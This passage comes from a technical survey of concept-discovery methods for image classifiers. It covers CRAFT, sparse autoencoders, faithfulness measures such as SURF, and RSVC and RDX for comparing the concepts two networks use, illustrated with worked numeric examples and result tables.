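Fel and colleagues trained online participants with examples of a classifier's predictions and explanations, then asked them to predict its output for new images without explanations. Between 22 and 32 people saw explanations from each concept method in each task. A method's utility score is the average accuracy of the people who trained with its explanations, divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

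| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT with maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Best saliency method | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

The husky task tests whether people can spot a biased classifier. By the last session, participants with CRAFT correctly predicted 95.5% of the classifier's outputs, compared with 72.7% for ACE and 62.9% without explanations. ACE has no maps, so CRAFT without maps is the fairer comparison, and it still did better than ACE in all three tasks. In the leaves task, CRAFT's advantage over the best saliency method was tiny. In the fox task, which tested whether people understood complex failures, participants did worse with either concept method than with no explanation.

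These tests measure how well people understand one classifier. Comparing two classifiers would need a different experiment, in which participants predict which images the two classify differently.

### The two methods on one class

For the ImageNet class "church", CRAFT's main concepts in a ResNet-50 were a vault, a cross and stained glass. The table compares how the two methods would analyse that class.

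| | ACE | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 50 training images labelled "church" | Images that the network classifies as "church" |
| Pieces | Segments at three scales, padded with grey | Rectangular crops |
| A concept | A cluster of similar segments | A non-negative direction, with a coefficient for each crop |
| A piece with a cross and stained glass | Belongs to one cluster | Can have a positive coefficient for both |
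| Importance | TCAV score | Total Sobol index |
| Main settings | Segment scales, layer, number of clusters, rules for discarding | Crop size, starting layer, number of concepts, which concepts to split |

All these settings can change the result. Crops that show a whole façade will mix the cross with the window, while very small crops may show only stone and glass. The usual values are conventions. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool based on ACE, uses 10 clusters by default instead of 25 and lets the user change the number.

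### Later changes to the steps

Some successors alter the factorisation. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, object that NMF reconstructs activations without checking whether the head treats the reconstruction in the same way. They took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and passed CRAFT's reconstructions through the head. For the class "train", only 40% were still correct. FACE adds a second term to the quantity that NMF minimises,

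½‖A − UW‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UW))

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities move, and λ sets how much this counts. With this term, all the reconstructions kept their correct class.

The change also affects which concepts rank as most important. For "rabbit", CRAFT's most important concept was the head and FACE's was the fur on the body. For "grey hair", CRAFT highlighted hair, ICE the forehead and FACE other facial features. All three methods analysed the same network, so if two models were analysed with different methods, a difference this large could easily come from the methods rather than the models. FACE also adds a setting, λ, that may need tuning for each task. In their tests of the number of concepts, Bhusal and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and 10⁵ for a dataset of faces. They did not test whether people understand the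 resulting concepts.

*HU-MCD* replaces ACE's segments with masks from SAM, a large segmentation model, and clusters their features. According to *ConceptScope* (2025), HU-MCD finds objects, parts and backgrounds but has trouble with textures, colours and subtypes. ACE's cruder segments can capture a texture because they don't have to follow the outline of an object.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order and starts with names. A language model lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model locates any that appear in the images. ConEx keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of a class's images and cover enough of the object, which left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet. To avoid grey padding, it applies the segment's mask at every layer of a convolutional network, and in a vision transformer it averages only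 the patch tokens that overlap the segment.

In a study, 58 participants matched a highlighted concept to the right one of five explanations 72% of the time with ConEx and 58% of the time with ACE. But because ConEx's concepts are named in advance, it can't find a cue that the language model doesn't list, which brings back some of the limitation that discovery was meant to remove. The language model might list jerseys for basketball, but probably not a hospital tag for arthritis.

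*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) also names the concepts in its decomposition. It reports that ICE, CRAFT and FACE tend to highlight coarse regions or isolated textures, while its own concepts correspond to parts, materials and elements of a scene. The comparison uses only example images, so it can't establish how often this happens.

### Why two models' lists do not line up

CRAFT numbers concepts arbitrarily, because swapping two rows of W and the matching columns of U leaves their product unchanged. Concept 3 in model A therefore needn't correspond to concept 3 in model B. Sorting by importance fixes the order within each model, but the third most important concept may be water in one and grass in the other. The concepts' directions can't be compared directly either, because the chosen layer may have 512 neurons in one model and 2,048 in the other. Even if the layers are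 the same size, neuron 7 in one needn't correspond to neuron 7 in the other.

CRAFT may not even analyse the same images for both models, because it selects the images that each model assigns to the class. If a model mistakes geese for ducks, its "duck" analysis will include geese. Researchers can avoid this by giving both models the same crops, but CRAFT will still group the crops according to each model's own activations. Model A may have one concept for water, while model B has separate ones for ripples and reflections, or a single concept for birds on water.

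Changing the number of concepts changes both lists. Zhang and colleagues point out that PCA keeps its existing directions when it adds another, whereas NMF computes a new set each time. If the three duck patches share one concept, the best one is proportional to (1, 0.77, 0.80), a mixture of water and feathers. Allowing a second concept replaces this mixture with separate concepts for water and feathers. Bhusal and colleagues found that FACE's scores for removing and adding concepts on ImageNet improved up to about 25 concepts and then levelled off. This supports using about 25, but it doesn't show that the network has 25 concepts or that two networks need the same number.

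The importance scores also change with the factorisation. In the duck example, water had a Sobol index of 0.1 and feathers 0.9. Suppose another factorisation splits the feathers into two concepts that each add 1.5 to the logit. The variances are then in the ratio 1 : 2.25 : 2.25, so water's index rises to 0.18 and the two feather concepts have 0.41 each, even though the network and its use of water are the same. If water has a higher index in one model than in another, the only reason could therefore be that CRAFT divided the other concepts more finely in the first model.

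For the same reason, the absence of "water" from model B's list is weak evidence that model B ignores water. The concept may have merged with another, split into several, or fallen below the rank at which the researcher stopped looking. Comparing the lists also requires matching concepts by their activations on the same images, as in RSVC, which builds on CRAFT.

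## Faithfulness and stability of discovered concepts

Before comparing the concepts discovered in two models, a researcher needs to know how well each set of concepts describes its model. Running the same algorithm again on the same activations may produce different concepts, and the concepts may account for only part of the model's output. Either problem can make the two sets differ even if the models use the same evidence.

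### One problem under different constraints

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that the main discovery methods solve the same dictionary-learning problem. Like CRAFT, each approximates the activations A by a product UW, where U contains coefficients and W contains directions. The methods differ in the constraints they place on U and W.

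| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | Each row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere |
| PCA | The directions in W are perpendicular and have length one |
| NMF (CRAFT, ICE) | U and W have no negative entries |
| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes U, and each row has at most K nonzero entries |

For a given number of directions, PCA has the smallest possible reconstruction error. But it can miss a concept that hardly varies, such as the head in photographs that all show a dog's head. It can also produce negative values for a layer whose real activations are never negative. K-means is the least accurate but stays close to real activations, and NMF lies between the two.

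Fel, Boutin and colleagues measured these trade-offs on ten ImageNet classes, using the layer before the head in three networks. In the table, instability measures how much the directions change when the method is rerun on different subsets of the data, so lower is better.

| Method | Error, EfficientNetV2 | Error, ResNet-50 | Error, MobileNetV2 | Zero coefficients, ResNet-50 | Instability, ResNet-50 |
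|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0% | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 44% | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 95% | 0.08 |

They prefer NMF because it does reasonably well on every measure and people found its concepts easy to interpret in earlier studies. For comparing models, the differences between networks matter more than the differences between methods. Each method's error is 0.18 or 0.19 higher in MobileNetV2 than in ResNet-50, while the best and worst methods differ by at most 0.12 within any network. The same method with the same settings therefore describes one network's activations more completely than another's.

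### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns the coefficients and the directions together. Its encoder turns an activation a into coefficients u, and its decoder adds up the directions in those proportions:

u = σ(aE + b)
â = uW

E and b are the encoder's weights and biases, and the rows of W are the concepts. Training adjusts all three to bring the reconstruction â close to a. The function σ sets most coefficients to zero. In a TopK SAE, it keeps only the K largest.

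In the duck example, patch 3 has the activation (2, 2, 3). Suppose an SAE has directions for water (2, 1, 0), feathers (0, 1, 3) and ripples (1, 1, 0), and the encoder computes coefficients of 1, 1 and 0.2. With K = 2, the SAE drops the ripples direction and reconstructs (2, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3).

An SAE's encoder computes the coefficients for a new image in one step, without the optimisation that CRAFT needs. SAEs also learn from small batches, so they can handle far more data. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained SAEs on all of ImageNet. For DINOv2, a successor to DINO, this meant more than 250 million patch tokens per pass through the data. Each dictionary covered all classes and usually had five times as many concepts as the layer has neurons. SAEs accept negative activations, so they also work on vision transformers. At the same sparsity, they reconstructed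 activations better than versions of NMF adapted for negative values.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

SAEs are less stable than the older methods. To measure this, Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained each one four times, changing only the random seed. For two dictionaries of k directions, all of length one, they compute

stability = (1/k) Σ wᵢ · w′π(i)

where π is the one-to-one matching that makes the sum as large as possible. Suppose one run finds (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The best matching pairs the two copies of (0, 1), with a cosine of 1, and the two remaining directions, with a cosine of 0.6. The stability is therefore 0.8.

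For a TopK SAE with 2,000 concepts on DINOv2, the stability was only 0.54. As a first approximation, a value of about 0.5 has been interpreted to mean that half of the concepts survive a rerun and the other half are new. But the average cosine would also be 0.54 if every concept had rotated by 57 degrees, so it doesn't show which concepts are reliable. In one case, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had a cosine of at most 0.58 with any concept in another run. Reporting each concept's best match would let readers see which ones to trust.

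### Keeping the directions near the data

An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere in activation space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues suspect that this freedom causes the instability, because where a direction ends up then depends partly on where it started. Their archetypal SAE makes every direction a weighted average of real activations. Storing all the activations would be impractical, so they first summarise them as 32,000 k-means centres, C. The dictionary is then

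W = MC + Λ

where each row of M contains non-negative weights that sum to one. With the centres (4, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 6), M could produce (2, 2, 3) but not (4, −2, 0). The centres are averages, so they can't reach the most extreme activations. In the relaxed version, RA-SAE, a small correction Λ therefore lets each direction move a limited distance away from these averages.

The table gives the results for DINOv2. R² is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. The last column is one minus the cosine between each direction and its most similar real activation, averaged over directions.

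| Method | R² | Stability | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9% | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 0.09 |
| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.06 |

RA-SAE is about as stable as NMF and reconstructs activations as well as an ordinary SAE. Its directions also resemble real activations, so a step along one of them is less likely to lead to an activation that no photograph produces.

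The size of the stability gain is harder to judge. In the published code, M starts from the same values in every run, so two runs that share centres also start with the same dictionary. Recomputing the centres for each run would be a stricter test. The directions in the RA-SAE dictionary are also more alike than those in the TopK SAE dictionary. One common direction accounts for 17% of the RA-SAE dictionary's total squared length, compared with 0.7% for the TopK SAE, so even unrelated RA-SAE dictionaries would probably match better. The paper also proves a bound on how much an archetypal dictionary can change, but when the data are identical, this bound is no tighter than the one implied by the dictionaries' size alone.

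A stable dictionary can still be wrong, so Fel, Lubana and colleagues tested dictionaries on 12 sets of collages. Each collage showed four objects from its set's pool of 9 to 20, and each dictionary had as many concepts as the pool had objects. For every object, they found the concept and threshold that best indicated whether it was present. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 81% for the TopK SAE and 94% for RA-SAE. Always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80% of the time, depending on pool size, so 81% is weak and the improvement is substantial.

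### Recombining concepts into the output

A dictionary can have low reconstruction error and still miss what the model uses. If the head weights for "duck" are (0.5, 0, 1), an error of 1 in the second neuron doesn't affect the "duck" logit, while the same error in the third changes it by 1.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, measure faithfulness using a surrogate, a function that receives only the explanation and tries to reproduce the model's output. They argue that the surrogate should be simple, because it stands for the reasoning a person would need to get from the concepts to the prediction. They also argue that it should use every part of the explanation, and that the measure should count errors on all classes.

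Earlier evaluations fall short of these standards. ACE and CRAFT test by deleting the most important concepts, but a deletion may be incomplete or disturb other concepts, and the altered input or activation may be unlike any real one. ICE passes reconstructed activations through the model's own head, but this test ignores the importance scores and checks only the correct class's logit and the top prediction. *ConceptSHAP*, another discovery method, trains a network with about a million parameters to rebuild the activations, so its result also depends on how well that network trains.

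Kumar and Ahuja propose Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), which multiplies each concept's coefficient by its importance and adds up the results. For class c, with coefficients u and importance scores α, the predicted logit is

ŷ_c = Σ α_ck u_ck

where the sum runs over the concepts k, and the head's constant term is added if there is one. SURF reports the average absolute error in the logits and an error in the probabilities,

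½ Σ |p_c − p̂_c|

where the sum runs over the classes. If the model gives duck, goose and swan probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the error is 0.2.

To test the measures, they built a perfect explanation that gives each class one concept, the direction of that class's head weight vector, and uses the vector's length as the concept's importance. They then randomised the importance scores, and then the directions as well. The table shows SURF's probability error and, for the other two measures, how often the surrogate chose the same class as the model. The ConceptSHAP results use the surrogate with its original training loss.

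| Explanation | SURF error | ICE agreement | ConceptSHAP agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 100% | 9.0% |
| Random importance | 0.862 | 100% | 9.0% |
| Random importance and directions | 0.883 | 3.3% | 97.6% |

ICE's measure doesn't detect random importance scores, and ConceptSHAP's measure gives the completely random explanation the best score. Only SURF's score gets worse at each step from the perfect explanation to the completely random one. However, the perfect explanation has exactly the form that SURF's surrogate assumes, so this check doesn't show that SURF scores other kinds of explanation fairly.

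### Faithfulness varies by method and by model

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to a ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned on photographs from 101 categories, with five concepts per class. The 2025 version of *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* repeats the test on two other convolutional networks in an appendix. The table gives the probability errors. MCD represents each concept as a subspace spanned by several directions, and HU-MCD adds image segmentation.

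| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG11 | Inception V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 0.844 | 0.652 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 0.884 | 0.754 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 0.616 | 0.595 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 0.738 | 0.327 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | – | – |
| SAE | 0.195 | 0.567 | 0.226 |

On ResNet-50, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP did about as badly as the random explanation, partly because SURF treats importance scores as weights and CRAFT's Sobol indices are not designed to be weights. For patch 3 of the duck example, both coefficients are 1 and the Sobol indices are 0.1 and 0.9, so SURF predicts a logit of 1 instead of 4, even though the factorisation reproduces the activation exactly. This favours MCD, because Kumar and Ahuja computed its importance scores from the head's weights.

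CRAFT's result therefore shows that a reader can't recover the output by combining its concepts with its importance scores. The concepts themselves may still contain the necessary information, although Bhusal and colleagues' test of CRAFT's reconstructions suggests that the concepts lose some of it. Kumar and Ahuja add that most methods find concepts using images from a single class, so those concepts describe images of other classes poorly.

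Faithfulness also varies by model. The SAE's error was nearly three times as high on VGG11 as on ResNet-50, and MCD did better than ICE on ResNet-50 and Inception V3 but worse on VGG11. These results come from only one network of each architecture, so the differences may not hold for the architectures in general.

The choice of error measure can change how the models rank. With the SAE, ResNet-50 had the lowest probability error but the highest average logit error, at 1.04 compared with 0.47 for VGG11 and 0.35 for Inception V3. This may be because the networks' logits differ in scale. Kumar and Ahuja also suggest that the other two networks may have more nuanced probabilities, which small logit errors can disturb.

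Kumar and Ahuja couldn't apply ICE or CRAFT to a vision transformer that estimates people's ages, because some of its activations are negative. The SAE surrogate's estimates differed from the transformer's by 3.67 years on average, while the transformer's average error was 5.14 years.

### When one concept list is more complete

Suppose models A and B both give "duck" an average logit of 10. The concepts discovered in A account for 90% of that logit, and those discovered in B account for 60%.

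| Contribution to the logit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 4 | 3.5 |
| Beak | 3 | 2.5 |
| Water | 2 | Not found |
| Unexplained | 1 | 4 |

Model B may also use water, even though water appears only in model A's list. Water could contribute 2 of the unexplained 4 in model B's logit. A small remainder doesn't rule out missing concepts either, because their contributions can cancel out. Model A's remainder of 1 could consist of one missing concept that adds 4 and another that subtracts 3.

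The researcher can test directly whether model B uses water, either with a CAV or by editing images. A linear probe on the unexplained part of the activation, a − â, can show whether the dictionary has left out information about water. Adding concepts to model B's dictionary until it recovers 90% of the output would make the lists more comparable, but it may split existing concepts, and it doesn't always work. In Kumar and Ahuja's tests, CRAFT, ICE and ConceptSHAP improved little or got worse with more concepts, while SAEs improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off.

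The dimensions of a model's representation that are hardest to name can matter as much as the rest. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, used 50 dimensions to describe the similarities between images in each of 162 models. People found no pattern in 78% of the dimensions that were least shared between models. Yet the least shared dimensions contributed about as much to reconstructing a model's similarities as the widely shared ones.

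### What to report with a comparison

Any comparison of discovered concepts should include three results for each model, computed on the same held-out images.

- Reconstruction error. This should come with the layer, the number of concepts and the number active per image, since changing any of these can change the error.
- Agreement across seeds. Researchers should measure it in the same way as agreement between the models. In Mahner and colleagues' study, agreement scores between models reached at most 0.54, while the median for repeated runs on the same model was 0.84. The best score was therefore 64% of what a rerun typically achieves. They also corrected for chance by shuffling the images.
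- Output recovered. SURF works only at the final linear layer. At earlier layers, researchers can pass the reconstruction through the rest of the network and compare the probabilities with the originals, although this doesn't test the importance scores. Each model also needs its own random baseline, because a model that spreads its probability over many classes can have a low error even with a poor explanation.

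## Matching discovered concepts between two models

If a discovery method finds ten "duck" concepts in each of two models, a researcher can pair them across the models by comparing their responses to the same images. Researchers can use at least three criteria to decide whether two networks share a concept.

- Same top images. The images with the highest coefficients for the concept are the same in both models.
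- Correlated strengths. The coefficients in the two models rise and fall together over all images.
- Predictability. A simple function of model B's activations, usually a weighted sum of neurons, reproduces the coefficients in model A.

### Why the same top images are not enough

An invented example with nine image patches shows how the criteria can disagree. The table gives the strength of one concept from each model.

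| Patches | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Three blue lakes | 5 | 5 |
| Three grey rivers | 4 | 0 |
| Three blue skies | 0 | 4 |

Model A's concept responds to water and model B's to blue, and the correlation between them over all nine patches is −0.14. But the lakes are the top three patches for both concepts, so someone who saw only those would probably call both "lake".

Model B may still encode water. If one of its neurons outputs 4 for the skies and 0 elsewhere, and another outputs 4 for the grey rivers and 0 elsewhere, then "blue" minus the first neuron plus the second equals model A's water strength on every patch. Model A's water concept is then perfectly predictable from model B, even though its correlation with "blue" is zero or negative.

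Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, warn against relying on top images for this reason. Their follow-up, *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025), compares, for example, a small network that classifies handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s at two points in its training, when it was 94% and 98% accurate. NMF found three concepts at each point, and the top images were practically the same. The differences were in smaller coefficients, for digits the weaker network was less certain about, and a display of top images leaves those out.

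### Matching single neurons

Researchers compared individual neurons before they compared discovered concepts. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an early convolutional network on ImageNet from different random starting points. The four networks reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. For each neuron in the first network, the researchers found the most correlated neuron in the same layer of the second. The table gives the share of neurons whose best match had a correlation of 0.5 or less.

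| Convolutional layer | Neurons without a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

This may be because the networks divide the same information differently. One might use six neurons to represent faces and the other five, which leaves a neuron without a partner. Li and colleagues therefore also predicted each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 neurons was enough for a good prediction. In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues could not explain why.

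*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extends matching by correlation to eight models: three ResNet-50s (one trained with labels, one with DINO and one with CLIP), two vision transformers and three image generators.

1. Generate 1,600 images with one of the generators and run them through the other models.
2. Resize each neuron's activation map, which records its response at every position, and correlate it with every map in the generator over all images and positions.
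3. Keep a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five most correlated.
4. Keep the generator's neurons that have a partner in every model, and group those that respond alike.

About 50 concepts typically remain, such as object parts, contours and the colour red. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) still uses Rosetta neurons, for example to pair image generators with CLIP-style encoders of four sizes.

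The method searches for what models have in common. Kondapaneni and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure how similar two networks are overall or find the neurons that make them different. A concept can also be missing from the list because one model represents it across several neurons.

### RSVC step by step

Kondapaneni and colleagues' RSVC method uses the predictability criterion but predicts discovered concepts instead of single neurons. It works on one class at a time.

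1. Take 100 images per model that the model assigns to the class, and cut each into 16 patches. Resize the patches to the network's input size and record their activations, usually at the layer before the head.
2. Factorise each model's activations into k = 10 concepts, as CRAFT does. ResNets use ordinary NMF, and vision transformers use a version that allows negative numbers in the concept directions but not in the coefficients.
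3. Pool the patches from both models. With the directions fixed, compute each model's coefficients on this shared set.
4. Fit a sparse regression that predicts the coefficients of one concept in model A from the activations of model B.
5. On images not used for the regression, correlate the predicted coefficients with the real ones. This correlation is the concept's similarity score.
6. Repeat the last two steps in the other direction, and also predict each model's concepts from its own activations as a baseline.

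If uᵢ is the concept's coefficient for patch i in model A and aᵢ is model B's activation for the same patch, the fourth step chooses weights w that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ (aᵢ · w − uᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The second term is the sparsity penalty, with λ = 0.1. It reduces overfitting, but it may also lower the score of a concept that model B spreads thinly over many neurons.

The regression uses model B's full activations because model B's ten concepts may divide up the image features differently from model A's. Suppose model A has one concept for a dog's ears and snout together, and model B has a separate concept for each. If ears and snouts vary independently and equally, model A's concept has a correlation of 0.71 with either of model B's, but a regression that uses both predicts it perfectly. But if model A encodes only the sum of ears and snout, it can predict "ears" with a correlation of at most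 0.71. The similarity from B to A can therefore be higher than the similarity from A to B.

RSVC measures a concept's importance with concept integrated gradients. It raises all coefficients steadily from zero to their real values, averages the gradient of the output with respect to the concept's coefficient along the way, and multiplies that average by the coefficient's real value. With a linear head, the result is the concept's contribution to the logit. For the duck patch in the CRAFT example, the contributions are 1 for water and 3 for feathers.

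A *replacement test* measures how much errors in the predicted coefficients change model A's output. It replaces one concept's real coefficients in model A with those predicted from model B's activations, rebuilds model A's activations and passes them through its head. If the feathers coefficient predicted from model B is 0.5 instead of 1, the duck logit is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. If the coefficient predicted from model A's own activations is 0.9, the logit is 1 + 2.7 = 3.7. The test compares these two logits so that it doesn't count errors that also occur when predicting from model A's own activations.

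For concepts that match poorly, Kondapaneni and colleagues show three sets of patches: those with the highest real coefficients, those where the predicted coefficient is furthest above the real one, and those where it is furthest below. The last two sets suggest what model B confuses with the concept or leaves out of it.

### A planted pink square

To test RSVC on a known difference, Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s from scratch on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs. They added a pink square, 20 pixels wide, at a random position in some of the images. For the first network, the square appeared on 70% of the images of the common eider, a species of duck, and on no other species. For the second, it appeared on half of the images of every species, so it did not indicate the species. Both networks were about 34% accurate on the test images.

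RSVC found a concept in the first network whose top patches all contained the square. The second network's similarity to this concept was close to zero, and the patches where its predictions were too high suggested that it could not distinguish the square from the background. Its similarity to two other eider concepts, the bird's black and white pattern and the water behind it, was very high, so the low score for the square reflected the planted difference and not a general mismatch.

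RSVC therefore found that two equally accurate networks relied on different evidence, without anyone naming the cue. This was an easy case, though, because the second network's training favored discarding the square. Its last layer apparently neither encoded the square nor passed it to the head. A harder test would use a network that encodes the square but gives it no weight. RSVC would probably report the square as shared in that case.

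### Four pairs of networks

Kondapaneni and colleagues next compared four pairs of networks. Two pairs differ in size: ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 (70.6% and 79.8% accurate on ImageNet), and ViT-S and ViT-L (81.3% and 85.8%). The networks in each of the other two pairs are about equally accurate. One pair is ResNet-50 and ViT-S, and the other is two transformers, one pretrained with DINO and one with MAE, that were both fine-tuned on NABirds. MAE is a self-supervised method that hides most of an image and trains the network to fill in the hidden parts.

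In all four pairs, most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. The ResNets also had many concepts with low similarity, but these were mostly unimportant. In every pair except DINO and MAE, several concepts of medium or high importance had low or medium similarity. Kondapaneni and colleagues conclude that a few important concepts are nearly unique to one model, but that most of the difference between models comes from the many concepts of medium similarity and medium importance.

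The replacement test supports this. The less similar a concept was relative to the baseline, the more the replacement changed the rebuilt activations. The replacement changed the class probabilities and predictions mainly when the concept was important.

For DINO and MAE, the average similarity was 0.80 in both directions, and it was 0.80 again when both were fine-tuned with another random seed. Two DINO networks fine-tuned with different seeds scored 0.89, so a gap of 0.11 below perfect prediction can arise without any difference in pretraining. In the replacement test, the two networks' outputs changed about as much as those of the other pairs, although their similarity scores had fallen less, so the high similarity doesn't mean that they behave alike. Both networks had also been fine-tuned on the same bird labels, which may have made them more alike than the encoders they started from.

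Comparing ResNet-50 with ViT-S doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the two models also differ in training data. ViT-S was trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k dataset before it was trained on ImageNet.

The scores also depend on the settings. Raising the number of concepts from 5 to 20 made the factorisations more accurate but added a disproportionate number of concepts with low similarity. The count of "unique" concepts therefore depends partly on the choice of k = 10. For some of the vision transformers, even the model's own activations predicted certain important concepts poorly, so a low score between two models has to be compared with this baseline.

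To see how similarity relates to training, Kondapaneni and colleagues compared one ResNet-18 trained on NABirds with four others.

| The other ResNet-18 | Concepts with low similarity |
|---|---|
| Same data, different seed | Few |
| Trained without 169 classes of waterbirds | Slightly more |
| Trained on birds and cars | Many more |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned on birds | Most |

The second row is surprising. After training, the researchers froze this network's encoder and fitted a new head on all the birds. It reached only 25% accuracy, compared with 34% for the network that had seen waterbirds. Yet nearly all the concepts matched, so two networks can be highly similar on most concepts and still differ by nine percentage points in accuracy.

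To compare many layers roughly, they skipped the regression, correlated the two models' coefficients, and kept the best match for each concept. Similarity was highest in early layers, fell with depth, and rose slightly near the output. Roughly the first half of ResNet-50's layers resembled the first four blocks of ViT-S, which agrees with the results from CKA.

### Hands lifting a barbell

One of ResNet-50's concepts for the class "barbell" responds to hands and arms lifting a bar, often in front of the uprights of a squat rack. ViT-S predicted this concept poorly. Its predictions were too high for patches dominated by weight plates and too low for patches with hands, people and racks. Kondapaneni and colleagues say this suggests that ViT-S doesn't represent the specific concept of hands lifting barbells.

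ViT-S may still recognise hands despite this low score. Suppose it has one neuron for hands and one for barbells, and that hands and barbells each appear in 10% of patches, independently of each other. If ResNet-50's concept is active only where both occur, the best weighted sum of the two neurons has a correlation of only 0.43 with it. ViT-S would then get a low score even though it encodes both parts perfectly, because it would lack a linear signal for the combination.

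The difference matters at this layer because the head is also linear and can't give "hands on a barbell" its own weight if no weighted sum of neurons represents it. The conclusion would be weaker at an earlier layer, because later layers could still combine the two parts.

Other poorly matched concepts include the tail of a blue jay, which DINO represents and MAE apparently doesn't, and mixed fruit, which ViT-S uses for "strawberry" and ResNet-50 can't reproduce. These descriptions are interpretations of small sets of patches, selected partly because they were easy to interpret. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, described the sets much as the researchers had. It also judged the two sets to differ in meaning in all six reported examples. Every example came from a poorly matched concept, so this doesn't show whether GPT-4o would also judge the sets to differ for a well-matched one.

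### Whether the second model uses the concept

The similarity score measures whether model B encodes model A's concept, meaning that model B's activations contain enough information to predict it. The importance score measures how much model A's output relies on the concept. Neither score involves model B's head, and the replacement test uses only model A's head.

RSVC would therefore find no difference between two classifiers that share an encoder but have different heads, even if one relies on the background much more than the other. One such pair is a network before and after Kirichenko and colleagues retrain its last layer.

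It follows that a poor match is more informative than a good one.

| | Model B predicts the concept well | Model B predicts the concept poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Important to model A | Model B could use it, but may not | Model A uses evidence that model B's linear head probably can't |
| Unimportant to model A | Model B may use it even though model A doesn't | Little follows for either model's decisions |

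Even the interpretation of the upper right cell holds only if the concept's score is well below the baseline that model A reaches with its own activations. Otherwise, the regression may be failing.

A good match can also come from a correlated feature. If blue jays' tails appear mostly in patches with a lot of blue, a model that encodes only the colour will predict the tail concept fairly well. RSVC draws all its patches from images of one class, where such associations may be stronger than in images generally.

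To find out whether model B uses a matched concept, the researcher has to test model B itself. To measure sensitivity, the researcher can use patches with high and low coefficients in model A as the concept images for a CAV in model B, then compute the derivative of model B's logit along that CAV. To measure dependence, the researcher can remove the hands from photographs of barbells and compare the change in both models' logits.

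### Looking for the differences directly

RSVC extracts each model's concepts separately and then compares them. When two models are similar, most of their concepts overlap, and the small differences are hard to see. In *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore search for the differences first. Their method, RDX, uses no dictionary of concepts and needs no training. For models A and B and a set of images, it works as follows.

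1. For each image, rank all the others by how close their activations are, separately in each model.
2. For each pair of images, compare the rank in model A, d_A, with the rank in model B, d_B, using the difference g = tanh(γ (d_A − d_B) / min(d_A, d_B)), where γ controls how quickly g levels off.
3. Cluster the images so that pairs with a strongly negative g, which are close in model A but not in model B, end up together.
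4. Show a grid of 9 to 25 images from each cluster.

Dividing by the smaller rank weights close neighbours more heavily. A pair ranked 1 in model A and 101 in model B gives −100 before the tanh, while a pair ranked 500 and 600 gives −0.2, although the ranks differ by 100 in both cases.

RDX recovered several planted differences. In one test, each bird photograph was represented by scores for 112 named attributes, but the second model lacked the score for spotted wings. RDX produced grids in which only the second model mixed birds with and without spots. The grids from a form of NMF were nearly the same for both models and unrelated to spots. RDX was also used to compare DINO with its successor, DINOv2, without knowing the differences in advance. It found that only DINOv2 put tan gibbons and gibbons with white chin fur in separate groups.

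RDX also beat NMF, PCA, k-means and sparse autoencoders on a numerical measure, the share of image pairs in a grid that are closer together in model A than in model B. RDX searches for nearly this quantity, so the result is unsurprising. The comparison doesn't include RSVC's regression. Kondapaneni and colleagues advise against optimising the measure. They also report that only some of the differences RDX found between models of maple trees corresponded to differences in classification. RDX compares encoders and has no importance score, so other methods are needed to test whether a model uses the concepts RDX finds.

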